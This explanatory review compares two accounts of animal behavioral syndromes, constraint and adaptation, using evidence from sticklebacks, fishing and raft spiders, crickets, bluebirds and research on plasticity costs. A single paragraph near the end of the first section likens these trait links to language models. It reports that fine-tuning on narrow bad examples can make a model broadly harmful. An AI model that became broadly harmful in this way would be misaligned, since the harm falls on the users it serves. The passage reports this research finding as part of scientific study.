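# Behavioral Syndromes: Adaptive Combinations of Traits or Constraints from Limited Plasticity?

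## What is a behavioral syndrome, and how do the two explanations of it differ?

A behavioral syndrome is a correlation, across the individuals of a population, between different behaviors or between one behavior in different contexts. The great tit, a common European garden bird, is a well-studied example. Great tits that explore unfamiliar surroundings quickly also tend to be more aggressive, less wary of new objects and more set in their routines than slow explorers. Biologists have found syndromes in mammals, birds, lizards, amphibians, fish, molluscs and arthropods. Many biologists use "animal personality" for consistent individual differences in a single behavior and "syndrome" for the correlation between behaviors, as Han and Dingemanse (2015) do in *Effect of diet on the structure of animal personality*.

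Behavioral ecology, the study of how behavior serves survival and reproduction, needs to explain why such correlations exist. The field took up the question seriously after *Behavioral syndromes* (Sih, Bell and Johnson, 2004) combined scattered findings into one framework. Until then, most behavioral ecologists had studied contexts such as feeding, mating and escape from predators separately, and had assumed that an animal could do whatever was best in each. This amounts to assuming unlimited plasticity. Plasticity is the ability of one individual or genotype to change its behavior with the circumstances. An animal with unlimited plasticity would be fierce toward rivals and careful near predators. Its behavior in one context would not limit its behavior in another, so it would never be harmed by behaving too consistently.

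Real animals do seem to be harmed by behaving consistently across contexts. Larvae of the streamside salamander live in streams where sunfish eat them. Sih and colleagues describe experiments in which the larvae that were more active in clean water were also more active in water carrying chemical traces of sunfish. Activity in safe water goes with faster growth, but activity near sunfish gets larvae eaten, so a larva would do best to be active in safe water and still near sunfish. Biologists call it carryover when a tendency that benefits an animal in one context also appears in another.

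Animals can adjust their behavior and still show a behavioral syndrome, because a syndrome depends on how individuals rank relative to one another. Every individual in a population may become much less aggressive when a predator appears, but if those that were most aggressive before are still the most aggressive afterward, the correlation holds. An explanation of syndromes therefore has to show why animals adjust a good deal but not fully.

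The correlation has to hold between individuals, not just within one individual over time. Garamszegi, Markó and colleagues (2015), in *Among-year variation in the repeatability, within- and between-individual, and phenotypic correlations*, give a simple example. Suppose every bird explores and fights less in cold weather and more in warm weather. An observer who tests each bird once, on whatever day it turns up, will find that exploration and aggression are correlated, even though no bird is by nature more exploratory or aggressive than any other. Only repeated tests of the same individuals can separate the two kinds of correlation.

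The arithmetic shows how badly a single test can mislead. Write *R*₁ and *R*₂ for the repeatability of two behaviors, meaning the share of the variation in each that comes from lasting differences between individuals. The correlation that an observer sees in single measurements is then

*r*(observed) = *r*(between) × √(*R*₁*R*₂) + *r*(within) × √((1 − *R*₁)(1 − *R*₂)).

If both traits have a repeatability of 0.4, and their correlation is zero between individuals and 0.5 within them, the observed correlation is 0.3. Many researchers would report that as a syndrome. Garamszegi and colleagues point out that many studies rely on single measurements, and so assume without checking that the within-individual contribution is negligible.

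### The constraint account and the adaptive account

Sih and colleagues give two explanations for a syndrome. On the constraint account, behaviors are correlated because a shared mechanism keeps them from varying or evolving separately. For example, in the three-spined stickleback, a small fish that has become the standard animal for this research, males that are more aggressive toward other sticklebacks are also bolder toward predators. An early suggestion was that hormones from the gonads drive both behaviors. If so, a male with high hormone levels is aggressive, which helps him win contests, but also bold, whether or not that helps him. Biologists have similarly explained female spiders' killing of courting males as a carryover from voracious feeding.

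Under the adaptive explanation, behaviors are correlated because selection favored their combination. An animal that is bold and aggressive may do well, and so may one that is shy and peaceable, while an animal that mixes the two does worse than either. In *Adaptive behavioural syndromes due to strategic niche specialization*, Bergmüller and Taborsky (2007) apply this idea to a cichlid fish of Lake Tanganyika in which young fish help a breeding pair. A helper can stay and wait to inherit the territory, or leave early and breed elsewhere. A helper that is going to stay has little use for exploring, and aggression might get it into trouble with the breeders. In return for being allowed to stay, it digs sand out of the shelter. A helper that is about to leave needs to find a vacant territory and hold it, which takes both exploration and aggression. The two behaviors can therefore be correlated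 without any physiological link between them, because one strategy requires both and the other requires neither.

These positions are usually called the "constraints hypothesis" and the "adaptive hypothesis", names that Royauté, Hedrick and Dochtermann (2020), in *Behavioural syndromes shape evolutionary trajectories via conserved genetic architecture*, trace to Alison Bell's 2005 study of sticklebacks. Bergmüller and Taborsky call the two hypotheses non-exclusive. They say a constraint could last if the harm from carryover is small, if evolution has not yet had time to remove the constraint, or if separating the behaviors would do more harm than good. The last condition is close to the adaptive hypothesis, because selection would then keep the behaviors linked as the best option available to the animal.

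### Two things that "constraint" can mean

Writers on behavioral syndromes use "constraint" to mean two different things, and switching between them causes much confusion. It can mean that an individual animal cannot adjust its behavior enough during its lifetime to suit each context. It can also mean that a population cannot evolve more of one behavior without also evolving more of another.

Bell and Aubin-Horth (2010), in *What can whole genome expression data tell us about the ecology*, distinguish the two constraints by time scale. An animal that cannot become less bold and aggressive when a predator arrives is affected immediately. If the same heritable differences affect boldness and aggression across a population, the effects unfold over generations once selection starts to favor one trait and not the other. Duckworth (2010), in *Evolution of personality*, attributes the individual's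 constraint to the time that nerves, hormones and other physical machinery take to change, which sets an absolute limit on how fast behavior can follow events. The population's constraint comes from which heritable variants occur together.

Limited plasticity and genetic links between traits can each occur without the other. For example, each cricket in a population might have a fixed level of boldness and of aggression for life, with separate genes controlling the two traits. No cricket could adjust its behavior, but a breeder could still produce bold, unaggressive crickets in a few generations. In another species, fish might all cut their activity by 90% when they smell a predator, while the same genes determine which fish are most active both in safe water and near predators. Each fish would be very flexible, but selection for more activity in safe water would also increase activity near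 predators.

Researchers do not always distinguish limited plasticity in individuals from limits on how a population can evolve. Bell and Aubin-Horth, for example, describe the influence of one gene on several traits as the textbook cause of limited plasticity. Such a gene explains why individuals that rank high in one behavior also rank high in another, but it does not by itself explain why an individual fails to change its behavior when the situation changes. Something must also prevent the animal from increasing the gene's effect in one context and reducing it in the other. Evidence that individuals are inflexible is therefore not enough to show that a population cannot evolve, and most of the genetic tests concern only the population.

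### Genetic correlation and its two sources

The population-level claim depends on genetic correlation, the correlation between the heritable parts of two traits. This differs from the correlation observed between individuals, because individuals also differ for reasons they do not inherit. According to Bell and Aubin-Horth, genetic differences generally account for less than 35 percent of the variation in personality traits. Han and Dingemanse argue that the environment can also produce a syndrome. For instance, a low-protein diet early in life might make some animals permanently both more aggressive and bolder. A syndrome produced entirely in this way would be real, but it would not constrain a population's evolution, because offspring would not inherit it.

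Where the correlation is genetic, selection on one behavior moves the other. Breeders and biologists call the movement of the second trait a correlated response. For boldness and aggression, the standard equation for one generation is

change in boldness = *V* × *s*(boldness) + *C* × *s*(aggression),

where *V* is the heritable variance of boldness, *C* is the heritable covariance of boldness with aggression, and each *s* is the strength of selection acting directly on that behavior. Let both behaviors have a heritable variance of 1 and let *C* be 0.5, which makes the genetic correlation 0.5 as well. Suppose that rivals are many, so that selection on aggression is +1, and that predators are about, so that selection on boldness is −0.4. Boldness then changes by −0.4 + 0.5, or +0.1. The population grows bolder while selection is acting against boldness.

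This can change as aggression nears its best level, because selection on aggression then weakens, the second term shrinks, and boldness begins to fall. *Behavioral syndromes as evolutionary constraints* (Dochtermann and Dingemanse, 2013) concludes that, over short periods, an imperfect correlation more often makes a population's evolution slow and indirect than prevents it. The paper adds that with more than two traits, some combinations may have no heritable variation even though no two traits are perfectly correlated, and selection cannot move a population toward those combinations.

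Genetic correlations have two main sources, pleiotropy and linkage disequilibrium. In pleiotropy, one gene affects several traits. If a gene variant raises both aggression and boldness, an animal that inherits it gets both effects, and reshuffling genes cannot separate them. In linkage disequilibrium, variants of different genes occur together more often than expected by chance. For example, one gene may affect aggression and another boldness, but animals with the aggressive variant of the first tend to carry the bold variant of the second.

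Linkage disequilibrium fades unless something renews it. When an animal forms eggs or sperm, it shuffles the variants it inherited from its two parents. The shuffling is complete for genes on different chromosomes, so the association between their variants halves with each generation of random mating. A genetic correlation of 0.4 that rests on such an association falls to 0.2 after one generation, 0.1 after two and 0.05 after three. If biologists find a strong correlation of this kind in the wild, something must be renewing it about as fast as shuffling reduces it. The obvious candidate is selection that keeps removing animals with mismatched variants.

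As is usual, Royauté and colleagues tie pleiotropy to the constraint account, because a gene with two effects holds the behaviors together whether or not the combination is beneficial. They tie linkage disequilibrium produced by selection to the adaptive account, because it lasts only while selection favors the combination. Genes very close together on one chromosome are harder to classify because shuffling rarely separates them. If it does so in 1 percent of eggs and sperm, about 90 percent of the association remains after ten generations. This association is still called linkage disequilibrium, but it acts like pleiotropy, so Royauté and colleagues assign it to the constraint account.

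Pairing pleiotropy with constraint and linkage disequilibrium with adaptation is convenient but inexact. Pleiotropy can evolve. Sih and colleagues report the argument that if one gene causes a harmful correlation, selection should favor variants of other genes that weaken one of its two effects. They cite breeding experiments on fruit flies in which selection decoupled even tightly integrated proportions of small parts of the wing. By the same reasoning, selection could strengthen a useful double effect, so pleiotropy could also be adaptive in origin. Linkage disequilibrium does not always come from selection. Dochtermann and Dingemanse allow that other nonrandom events can cause it. The recent formation of a population from two different ones would be an example. Identifying which kind of genetic correlation an animal has therefore shows how easily the correlation will break down, but not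 how it arose.

### What each account predicts

The two accounts predict different results in four kinds of study. The row on comparing populations follows Sih and colleagues, and the row on random mating follows Royauté and colleagues. The other two rows are inferred from the accounts themselves.

| What researchers do | Constraint account | Adaptive account |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Compare populations that live under different selection | The same correlation appears in all of them, and populations that are bolder on average are also more aggressive on average | The correlation varies with local conditions: strong where the combination pays, weak, absent or reversed elsewhere |
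| (b) Let animals mate at random for some generations | The genetic correlation persists | The genetic correlation halves each generation, unless the genes lie close together |
| (c) Alter the suspected shared mechanism, such as a hormone | Both behaviors change together | With separate mechanisms, one behavior changes and the other stays put |
| (d) Measure the survival and reproduction of animals with different combinations | The usual combination does no better than others and may do worse; the rare animal that separates the behaviors does well | Animals with the usual combination do better than mismatched ones |

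Researchers have most often tested the two explanations by comparing populations. Bell's study of two stickleback populations found that they differed in the genetic correlation between two behaviors, which favors the adaptive account, although Royauté and colleagues note that the confidence intervals overlapped. Work on twelve Welsh populations also favors the adaptive account. As Dingemanse et al. (2020) summarize it, aggressiveness, exploration and approaching predators to inspect them were more tightly correlated in the six populations with a history of fish predators than in the six without. If a single hormone forced these behaviors to vary together, it should have done so in all twelve populations.

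A difference in correlation between two populations is not enough to show adaptation. Selection may have changed their genes, or the animals may be reacting to different surroundings, and Garamszegi and colleagues point out that comparing long-separated populations cannot distinguish these explanations. Their own data show how much a correlation can change without time for genetic divergence. They scored male collared flycatchers, small woodland birds, in one Hungarian population over eight breeding seasons. The correlation between wariness of new objects and aggression was positive in some years and negative in others, while aggression and risk-taking stayed positively correlated throughout. If the wariness result had come from eight populations instead of eight seasons, it might have been mistaken for local adaptation. These correlations combined variation between individuals with variation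 within them, so they do not prove that a true syndrome changed direction. They are still a reason to seek breeding data, or to study animals raised in a common environment, before drawing strong conclusions from a difference between places.

Random mating experiments give more direct evidence about the genes. Researchers bring animals into the laboratory, pair them without regard to their behavior, and estimate the genetic correlation again in each generation. Royauté and colleagues ran this test on field crickets. Researchers can use it without knowing how selection acted in the wild. This is a large advantage because the adaptive explanation makes few exact predictions about populations in which nobody has measured selection.

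The most direct way to test whether correlated behaviors share a mechanism is to alter that mechanism. Sih and colleagues suggest manipulating hormones, and reason that behaviors with a common mechanism should be harder to separate than behaviors that are statistically correlated but have independent mechanisms. In one of their examples, a single gene in fruit flies underlies correlations between how larvae forage, how they defend themselves against parasites and how adults forage. In another, "anxiety" in laboratory mice looks like one trait but may be the product of at least three tendencies (low activity, little exploration and avoidance of unpleasant stimuli) governed by regions on separate chromosomes. Experience can also separate behaviors. Aggression and boldness may be linked before an animal has met a predator but not afterward, which is hard to reconcile with a mechanism that always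 ties them together.

Without an intervention, researchers can still look for overlap by comparing which genes are active in the brain in different contexts, as Bell and Aubin-Horth propose. In male salmon, some of the genes whose activity differs between males that court females and males that sneak matings also differ in activity between fish that migrate and fish that stay another year in the river. Seventy percent of these shared genes differ in the same direction and to the same degree in both comparisons. That would fit a master switch controlling both sets of differences, but Bell and Aubin-Horth say nobody has tested for one. Two behaviors can involve many of the same genes and still be adjusted separately.

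Measuring the fitness of trait combinations tests the central claim of the adaptive account, but it is the hardest of the four tests to carry out. The adaptive account requires correlational selection, in which the fitness effect of one trait depends on the value of another. For example, boldness might help aggressive animals but hurt peaceful ones. Showing separately that bold animals and aggressive animals do well is not enough. Researchers must also compare animals with mismatched traits, such as bold but peaceful ones, and these are rare when a syndrome is strong.

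### Where the predictions coincide

Several of these contrasts disappear under plausible conditions. Populations that have lived under the same selection should share a correlation under either explanation, so a shared correlation supports the constraint explanation only if the populations faced different conditions. Royauté and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their own comparison of cricket populations, and it is part of why they added the random-mating test.

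The tests in the table can also give mixed results if selection produced the mechanism that links the traits. Suppose that boldness and aggression have been beneficial together for so long that evolution has put both under the control of one hormone. The correlation would then survive random mating, both behaviors would respond when an experimenter blocked the hormone, and animals with the usual combination would leave the most offspring. Rows (b) and (c) would support constraint and row (d) would support adaptation. These results would not contradict each other, because random mating and interventions on the mechanism show how a correlation is maintained now but are poor guides to why it arose. A stable correlation therefore does not prove that the combination is useless, let alone harmful.

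Cichlid helpers are a more ordinary case in which the two explanations overlap. Bergmüller and Taborsky found that helpers that explored more also displayed more aggressively at intruders, as their two-careers argument predicted, but a hormone acting on both behaviors would have produced the same correlation. Their finding on digging is more useful for distinguishing the explanations. The fish that displayed more dug less, but only while the breeding pair was present, which is when a helper has to be useful to stay in the group. A rigid mechanism should produce the same pattern whether or not the pair is there. However, the result comes from a dozen fish, and the researchers did not measure how the different combinations of behaviors affected survival or reproduction.

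Finally, evidence against constraint is not necessarily evidence for adaptation. *Phylogenetic meta-analysis reveals system-specific behavioural type–behavioural predictability correlations* (2023) pooled studies of many species to test whether an animal's average behavior is correlated with its predictability, meaning how closely it keeps to that average. The overall correlation did not differ significantly from zero, and the paper rejected a general constraint. An average near zero could mean that selection favors different combinations in different species, so that positive and negative correlations cancel out, or that the two traits are unrelated.

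The same question arises for language models, the AI systems that produce text. Developers first pretrain a model to predict a very large body of text, then fine-tune it on a smaller set of examples or rewards, usually to change how it behaves. Fine-tuning often also changes behaviors that the examples didn't cover. The most striking case is emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad example makes a model broadly harmful. Behaviors may change together because they depend on one internal mechanism, which makes it hard for training to change one alone, or because earlier training rewarded the combination. Language models do not breed, and most of the evidence concerns how training changes a given model rather than how the members of a population differ, so the nearest biological counterpart is the correlated response, not the syndrome itself. Random mating has no obvious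 equivalent in language models, but altering the suspected mechanism does, and it is much easier to do in a language model than in a fish.

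## Does aggression that pays in feeding spill over into mating?

The best-known example of aggression carrying over harmfully from feeding into mating is the female spider that kills and eats a courting male. Biologists call this sexual cannibalism, and it is most common in spiders and praying mantises. A female that eats a male after mating gets a meal and keeps his sperm, but a virgin that kills every male before mating leaves no offspring. The aggressive-spillover hypothesis explains attacks before mating as a side effect of aggression toward prey, which helps young spiders grow.

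### The argument from the raft spider

Arnqvist and Henriksson proposed the hypothesis in 1997 after studying the raft spider, *Dolomedes fimbriatus*, a European species that lives partly on the water. They had set out to test a different idea, Newman and Elgar's 1991 model of cannibalism, in which a female weighs a male's value as a meal against his value as a mate. Suppose a virgin can expect 400 offspring if she mates, and eating one male would add 10. Eating him is worthwhile only if it raises her risk of never mating by less than about 2.5 percentage points. Under this model, females should kill more readily when they are hungry or other suitors are plentiful.

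In the raft spider experiment, which Arnqvist (2002) summarizes, adult females received different food treatments and then met males in the laboratory. Only one of the model's assumptions held, and none of its five predictions did. Neither food, nor mating status, nor the size of either partner had a detectable effect on how females treated males, and many females never mated despite numerous chances. Johnson and Sih (2005) report in *Precopulatory sexual cannibalism in fishing spiders (Dolomedes triton)* that some virgins attacked every male they met. Females that ate more as adults, counting any males they ate, did not have more offspring. Arnqvist had suggested in 1992 that the killing might be an adaptive strategy, after recording 76 attacks on males, of which 6.6 percent ended in cannibalism before mating.

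Arnqvist and Henriksson propose instead that selection favors voracity, the readiness to attack prey, in juvenile spiders. Voracious juveniles eat more. A spider's body size is fixed at her last molt, so eating more as a juvenile makes her a larger adult, and larger females produce more offspring. But the same genes affect aggression at different ages and toward different targets, so voracious juvenile females become adults that also attack males. The most voracious females kill their suitors, and a few die unmated.

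Voracity can persist despite these losses if most voracious females gain from it. If every calm female mates, and voracious females that mate have 20 percent more offspring than calm ones, then voracious females have more offspring on average as long as fewer than one in six of them stays unmated.

A female could avoid this disadvantage by becoming calmer at maturity, or by staying aggressive toward insects but sparing males of her own species. The hypothesis therefore holds only if both changes are difficult. Arnqvist and Henriksson attributed the difficulty to genetic covariance between forms of aggression, which would constrain the population as well as the individual female.

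### What would demonstrate a costly carryover

To demonstrate spillover convincingly, researchers must show that juvenile females that are more aggressive than their peers remain so as adults, and that the females quickest to attack prey are the ones that attack males. They must also show that this aggression toward males leaves females with fewer offspring. The count must include females that had none, because under the hypothesis some voracious females never mate.

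The last requirement is a genetic correlation between attacks on prey and attacks on males. Showing that each is heritable is not enough. Researchers could, for example, breed from the females that attack prey fastest and check whether their daughters kill more courting males.

### Voracity and attacks on males in an American fishing spider

Johnson and Sih ran the first thorough test, on the North American relative *Dolomedes triton*. They followed 60 females from the last weeks of the juvenile stage until death, about five to six months. Twice a week they put a cricket on the water 30 centimeters in front of each spider and timed how long she took to attack. Once a female was adult, she also met a new courting male four times a week. During the first five meetings, the researchers stopped any copulation as it began so that they could measure her behavior repeatedly while she was still a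 virgin. In a third trial, they tapped her abdomen with a prod, which makes a fishing spider dive, and recorded how long she stayed under water.

Females attacked in 32 percent of the courtship trials, and the male died in 50 of 109 attacks. Voracious juveniles tended to become voracious adults (a correlation of 0.38). Voracity toward crickets was also correlated with attacks on males, at 0.35 when measured in juveniles and 0.39 in adults. Females that attacked males more readily also spent less time hiding under water, though this correlation was weaker, at 0.24. Because each female's scores came from many trials, temporary changes in mood or temperature are unlikely to explain much of this. The study meets the requirements of consistency and correlation, but a correlation of 0.39 accounts for only about 15 percent of the variation in attacks on males.

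The evidence that voracity increases reproductive success is weaker than it looks. Johnson and Sih report three correlations: 0.92 between juvenile voracity and feeding rate, 0.23 between feeding rate and adult size, and 0.50 between adult size and number of offspring. The first is partly built in, because a spider that did not attack in a trial could not feed in it. The second was barely significant in a one-tailed test. If juvenile voracity affects the number of offspring only through these steps, the three correlations multiply to about 0.11, which would explain roughly 1 percent of the variation in offspring. The same calculation for adult voracity, through feeding rate and egg sac mass, gives about 0.20. Voracity in this species may therefore benefit adults at least as much as juveniles. A female would then have little reason to become less voracious at maturity, and the remaining question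 would be why she does not spare males.

Females gained no measurable benefit from eating males. They ate between zero and four, and the number did not predict how many offspring they had after the researchers controlled for the females' condition at adulthood. But only 32 females hatched an egg sac. A sample of that size has at least an 80 percent chance of detecting a correlation only if it is about 0.5 or stronger, so the study could easily have missed a modest benefit.

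The same analysis could not detect the cost that the hypothesis predicts, because it left out every female that hatched no young, including any that had killed all their suitors. Johnson and Sih left fertility costs and heritability to later work. Their correlations are phenotypic, so they mix inherited differences with acquired ones. *Dolomedes triton* takes two years to mature, and the researchers observed only the last four to six weeks of the juvenile stage. Differences in earlier diet could have made some females more aggressive toward both crickets and males. The study therefore supports a behavioral syndrome in these spiders but does not test whether a genetic constraint explains it.

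### Tests that found no carryover

The strongest evidence against the hypothesis comes from the raft spider itself. Lokovšek, Kuntner and colleagues (2016), in *Mate choice and sexual size dimorphism, not personality, explain female aggression*, measured how voracious females were toward prey and how aggressive they were toward males. Females differed consistently in voracity, but the voracious ones were no more aggressive toward males. A female's tendency to attack a courting male depended instead on how large she was relative to him. Lighter females tended to have lower mating success. The hypothesis predicts the reverse, since the females at risk of dying unmated should be the voracious ones that grew large.

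Later work on the same species also weakens the claim that juvenile voracity lasts. Šramel, Kablar and colleagues (2024), in *Sex differences in the behavioural traits across ontogenetic stages*, tested raft spiders repeatedly from the juvenile stage to adulthood. Behavior changed as the spiders grew, and differently in females and males. Individual differences in boldness and in attacks on a simulated attacker were only weakly repeatable, and voracity toward prey does not appear among the behaviors with significant repeatability. The two studies are compatible, because adult females can differ reliably from one another over a few weeks even if they ranked quite differently as juveniles.

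Two other negative tests come from species in which females are several times larger than males. Kralj-Fišer, Schneider and colleagues (2011), in *Mate quality, not aggressive spillover, explains sexual cannibalism in a size-dimorphic spider*, collected young *Nephilengys livida* in Madagascar and raised them in the laboratory. Of 18 virgin females, 17 mated, and 8 of those killed the male during copulation. The researchers also tested 20 females twice each with prey, a rival female and a simulated predator. Aggression carried over from feeding to contests, since females that bit prey quickly were also more aggressive toward other females, but neither measure predicted whether a female killed her mate.

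In *Body Size, Not Personality, Explains Both Male Mating Success and Sexual Cannibalism*, Golobinek, Gregorič and Kralj-Fišer (2021) gave each of 54 female Mediterranean black widows a mealworm on two occasions and timed how quickly she reacted, wrapped it in silk and bit it. The repeatability of this voracity was 0.34. In 30 mating trials, 20 pairs mated and 9 males died. Voracity again predicted neither aggression toward males nor cannibalism.

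Both experiments are weak evidence against the original hypothesis. No *Nephilengys* female killed a male before mating, and every death among the black widows came during copulation. The hypothesis was meant to explain why a female would risk having no offspring, and these females did not take that risk. Kralj-Fišer and colleagues limit their conclusion to cannibalism after mating has begun.

The samples were also small. Only 12 of the 20 *Nephilengys* females in the behavioral tests had also been in mating trials, so at most 12 animals could be used to compare voracity with cannibalism. In the black widow study, two tests per female gave only a rough measure of her voracity. If the true correlation between voracity and attacks on males were 0.5, that imprecision alone would reduce the observed correlation to about 0.36, which a study of 30 females would detect about half the time. The result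 rules out a strong link between feeding and mating, but not one as weak as the link in *Dolomedes triton*.

Evidence from other species is mixed. Golobinek and colleagues list two more species in which voracious females cannibalized more before mating, the garden spider *Argiope aurantia* and the wolf spider *Lycosa hispanica*. They add that evidence of harm from high voracity is lacking, or that the effects are in the unexpected direction. Arnqvist and Henriksson did report harmful effects of cannibalism in a wild population of raft spiders. But these count as harm from voracity only if the voracious females are the ones killing males, and Lokovšek and colleagues did not find that correlation in the raft spider. According to Golobinek and colleagues, aggression is moderately heritable in two other spiders, but this leaves open whether attacks on prey and attacks on mates share the same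 genes.

### Mate choice, body size and hunger

If voracity does not explain why females kill males, there are three main alternatives. One is mate choice, in which females kill the males they do not want as fathers. In *Nephilengys livida*, females were more likely to kill males that were less aggressive toward rivals. A male of this species breaks off part of his genitals inside the female, which in related spiders blocks about 70 percent of later attempts by rivals to use the same opening. A female has two openings, so if she kills a poor male during the first copulation, she can keep the other opening for a better male. This explanation assumes that aggressive males are better fathers, which the study did not test. The study also did not measure the males' size, because too many of them had been eaten.

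Relative size could matter even if females do not choose, because a small male may be easier to catch. Black widow females were more likely to attack and kill males that were small relative to themselves, although Kralj-Fišer and colleagues doubted that ease of capture could matter where females are enormous, since no male could resist them. Drawing on Johnson's earlier work, the journalist Susan Milius reported in *The trouble with small male spiders* that large *Dolomedes triton* males do better mainly for mechanical reasons and less because females prefer them. In Johnson's large outdoor enclosures, one in four males failed at courtship and was eaten. In another American fishing spider, males and females of similar size were more likely to mate, according to *Mating and cannibalism dynamics of the fishing spider Dolomedes scriptus* (2022).

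Size does not explain every case. *Female mating rates and their fitness consequences in the common house spider* (2022) reports cannibalism before mating in 17 trials, about one in ten of those run. The difference in mass between female and male was larger in the trials where the male survived, the opposite of what the size explanation predicts.

The third alternative is hunger, which was Newman and Elgar's original idea. There is little support for it in the two *Dolomedes* species where researchers tested it most directly. Food treatments made no difference in raft spiders, and *Dolomedes triton* females in good condition attacked males at least as often as thin ones did. The evidence from black widows is less clear. Females with smaller abdomens, which may have been underfed, killed more often, but the result was borderline. Johnson and Sih acknowledge that eating a male could benefit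 a female when food is extremely scarce.

A field experiment on the wolf spider *Lycosa tarantula*, reported in *Sexual Cannibalism* (2008), better supports hunger as the explanation. Females lived in burrows at natural densities inside large enclosures. A third of them (24 of 72) killed at least one male, nearly always before mating with him, but most of these killers had already mated with another male. Of the 20 killers that also mated during the experiment, only three had killed a male before their first mating. Once females had sperm, they could eat later suitors at little risk. In *Dolomedes scriptus*, by contrast, mated females are less likely to kill.

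Restraint in virgin females does not rule out a behavioral syndrome, since the most voracious females could still be the most dangerous to males both before and after mating. But the *Lycosa* result undermines the idea that such a syndrome harms females' reproduction. If nearly all females mate before they start killing males, voracity may carry over into encounters with males without preventing any female from having offspring.

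### Costly aggression outside spiders

Male field crickets fight one another, and some also attack females. In *Intrasexual aggression reduces mating success in field crickets*, Tinsley and Bailey (2023) put each of 124 males with three opponents on successive days, then offered 96 of them up to three virgin females. Fourteen males attacked a female. Only 3 of those 14 mated, compared with 77 of the other 82. But males were not consistently aggressive from one opponent to the next, and those that fought other males more were no more likely to attack females.

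Tinsley and Bailey nevertheless call the attacks on females consistent with the aggressive-spillover hypothesis. They argue that the hypothesis requires neither consistent individuals nor a correlation across contexts, only that a behavior that evolved for one use also appears in another, where it does harm. This is a coherent idea about how a species evolved, but it leaves out the consistency and correlation that define a behavioral syndrome. If the males that fight most are not the males that attack females, the experiment does not show that the two behaviors are linked. The association between attacking females and failing to mate is also hard to interpret. A male that mated with his first female met no others, while a male that failed met up to three and so had more chances to attack one. Some of the association would therefore appear even if attacking females did not reduce a male's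 chance of mating.

Western bluebirds provide a stronger case. They nest in cavities, which are scarce, so a male has to defend his nest site while also competing for mates and helping to raise young. Duckworth (2006), in *Behavioral correlations across breeding contexts provide a mechanism*, measured male aggression experimentally in more than one of these contexts. The males that defended their nests most intensely had the fewest young that survived to leave the nest, counting those they fathered with other males' partners. These males were also fierce toward rival males, and that aggression, rather than nest defense itself, lowered their success. The males fiercest toward rivals brought less food to their mates during incubation, which disrupted incubation, and fewer young fledged.

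Unlike any of the spider tests, the bluebird study links a correlation across contexts to a measured loss of offspring. It also identifies the steps between them. Aggression carries over from nest defense to fights with rivals, but the loss of parental care may come from limited time or energy, since a male chasing a rival cannot feed his mate. The correlation does not show that the same genes affect nest defense and fighting. Duckworth also could not explain why this aggression persisted in the population even though it reduced the number of offspring. Aggressive males did not make up for the loss by fathering more young elsewhere.

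Later work on western bluebirds suggested an answer. The birds have been returning to Montana valleys where logging and farming had removed their old nesting trees and people have since put up nest boxes. They have been driving out mountain bluebirds, which arrived first. Milius reported that Duckworth tested males in eight study areas between 2001 and 2005 and found that aggressive males led the takeover and milder fathers later replaced them. Schardt (2008) reported in *Macho Birds vs Gentle Dads* that aggression fell quickly over five generations in a newly established population. Aggression therefore harms males in settled places but helps them at the edge of the range, and a study confined to one settled population would miss the benefit. The decline in aggression shows that the population was not stuck at a harmful level, though it does not show whether nest defense could have stayed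 high while fighting declined.

Aggression does not conflict with parental care in every bird. *Good guardian, bad parent* (2025) examined four species of Darwin's finch on Floreana Island, in the Galápagos. Male aggressiveness was highly repeatable, at about 0.60, but it did not predict how often males delivered food. Females with aggressive partners spent less time incubating, as in the bluebirds, but aggressive males did not differ from others in hatching success. *No Evidence of Trade-offs Between Aggression and Parental Provisioning* (Eufemia, 2025) found no conflict between male aggression and feeding the young in song sparrows. Rosvall (2011) studied aggression in female tree swallows, which compete for nest sites, and swapped newly hatched chicks between nests to help separate the effects of a mother's behavior from those of her eggs. Aggressive females had as many young as others,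 but the young were of lower quality.

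## Why would an animal not simply behave differently in each context?

Real animals do not have unlimited plasticity, and DeWitt, Sih and Wilson (1998) divided the reasons into costs and limits. A cost is the fitness an animal loses by being able to adjust, even if it always adjusts correctly. A limit is a failure to reach the best behavior because the animal adjusts too late, responds to the wrong cue or does not adjust enough.

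A fish that has to stop feeding every few minutes to look for predators loses feeding time even on days when no predator comes, and even if it never makes a mistake. *The genetics of phenotypic plasticity. X. Variation versus uncertainty* lists this kind of sampling among the possible costs of plasticity. The salamander larvae show a limit of plasticity, since they do not become still enough near sunfish to protect themselves. Langerhans and DeWitt (2002) describe a limit that comes from misreading cues, though in shells and not behavior. Snails that detect sunfish develop defenses even when the sunfish are species that do not eat snails, in which case the defense burdens the snails without any benefit.

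### How large are the costs?

To measure a cost of plasticity, researchers have to separate it from the cost of the trait itself. Murren, Auld and colleagues (2015), in *Constraints on the evolution of phenotypic plasticity*, illustrate this with water fleas, some of which grow a long head spine when they detect predators. Suppose one strain always grows a long spine, another a short one, and a third whichever suits the conditions. When predators are present, the flexible fleas and the always-long fleas have the same spine and bear the same cost of growing it. If the flexible fleas still leave fewer offspring, the difference is a cost of plasticity. By this standard, the food that a male bluebird fails to deliver while fighting is a cost of fighting, not of plasticity.

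Biologists long expected the costs of plasticity to be easy to find, but the evidence for them has been weak. Murren and colleagues report that, across the 536 tests in Van Buskirk and Steiner's 2009 meta-analysis, greater plasticity went with higher fitness in 262, lower fitness in 262, and no difference in fitness in 12. We would expect this balance if plasticity had no consistent effect on fitness. More results were statistically significant in both directions than chance alone would produce, but Murren and colleagues suspect that small samples, unpublished null results and repeated tests of related traits explain the excess.

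Newer experiments also suggest that plasticity does little to reduce fitness. Shamsid‐Deen and Whitney (2026), in *Phenotypic Plasticity in Arabidopsis thaliana Is Fitness‐Neutral*, grew 1,008 thale cress plants from 21 strains, with and without competitors, fertilizer and leaf-eating caterpillars, and found no loss of fitness from plasticity. In *Evolution of thermal tolerance and phenotypic plasticity* (2022), populations that evolved under rapid temperature swings became 1.5 to 2.9 times as plastic as their ancestor, yet their growth did not drop markedly when researchers moved them to steady temperatures.

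These tests may still miss real costs. De Lisle and Rowe (2023), in *Condition dependence and the paradox of missing plasticity costs*, show mathematically how differences in condition, meaning the total resources available to an individual, can hide them. Suppose flexibility reduces an animal's offspring by one, but only well-fed animals can be flexible, and being well fed adds three offspring. Flexible animals will then have two more offspring than inflexible ones, and a researcher who has not measured condition will conclude that flexibility is beneficial. In the simpler of their two models, the cost shows up only if it exceeds the benefit of good condition.

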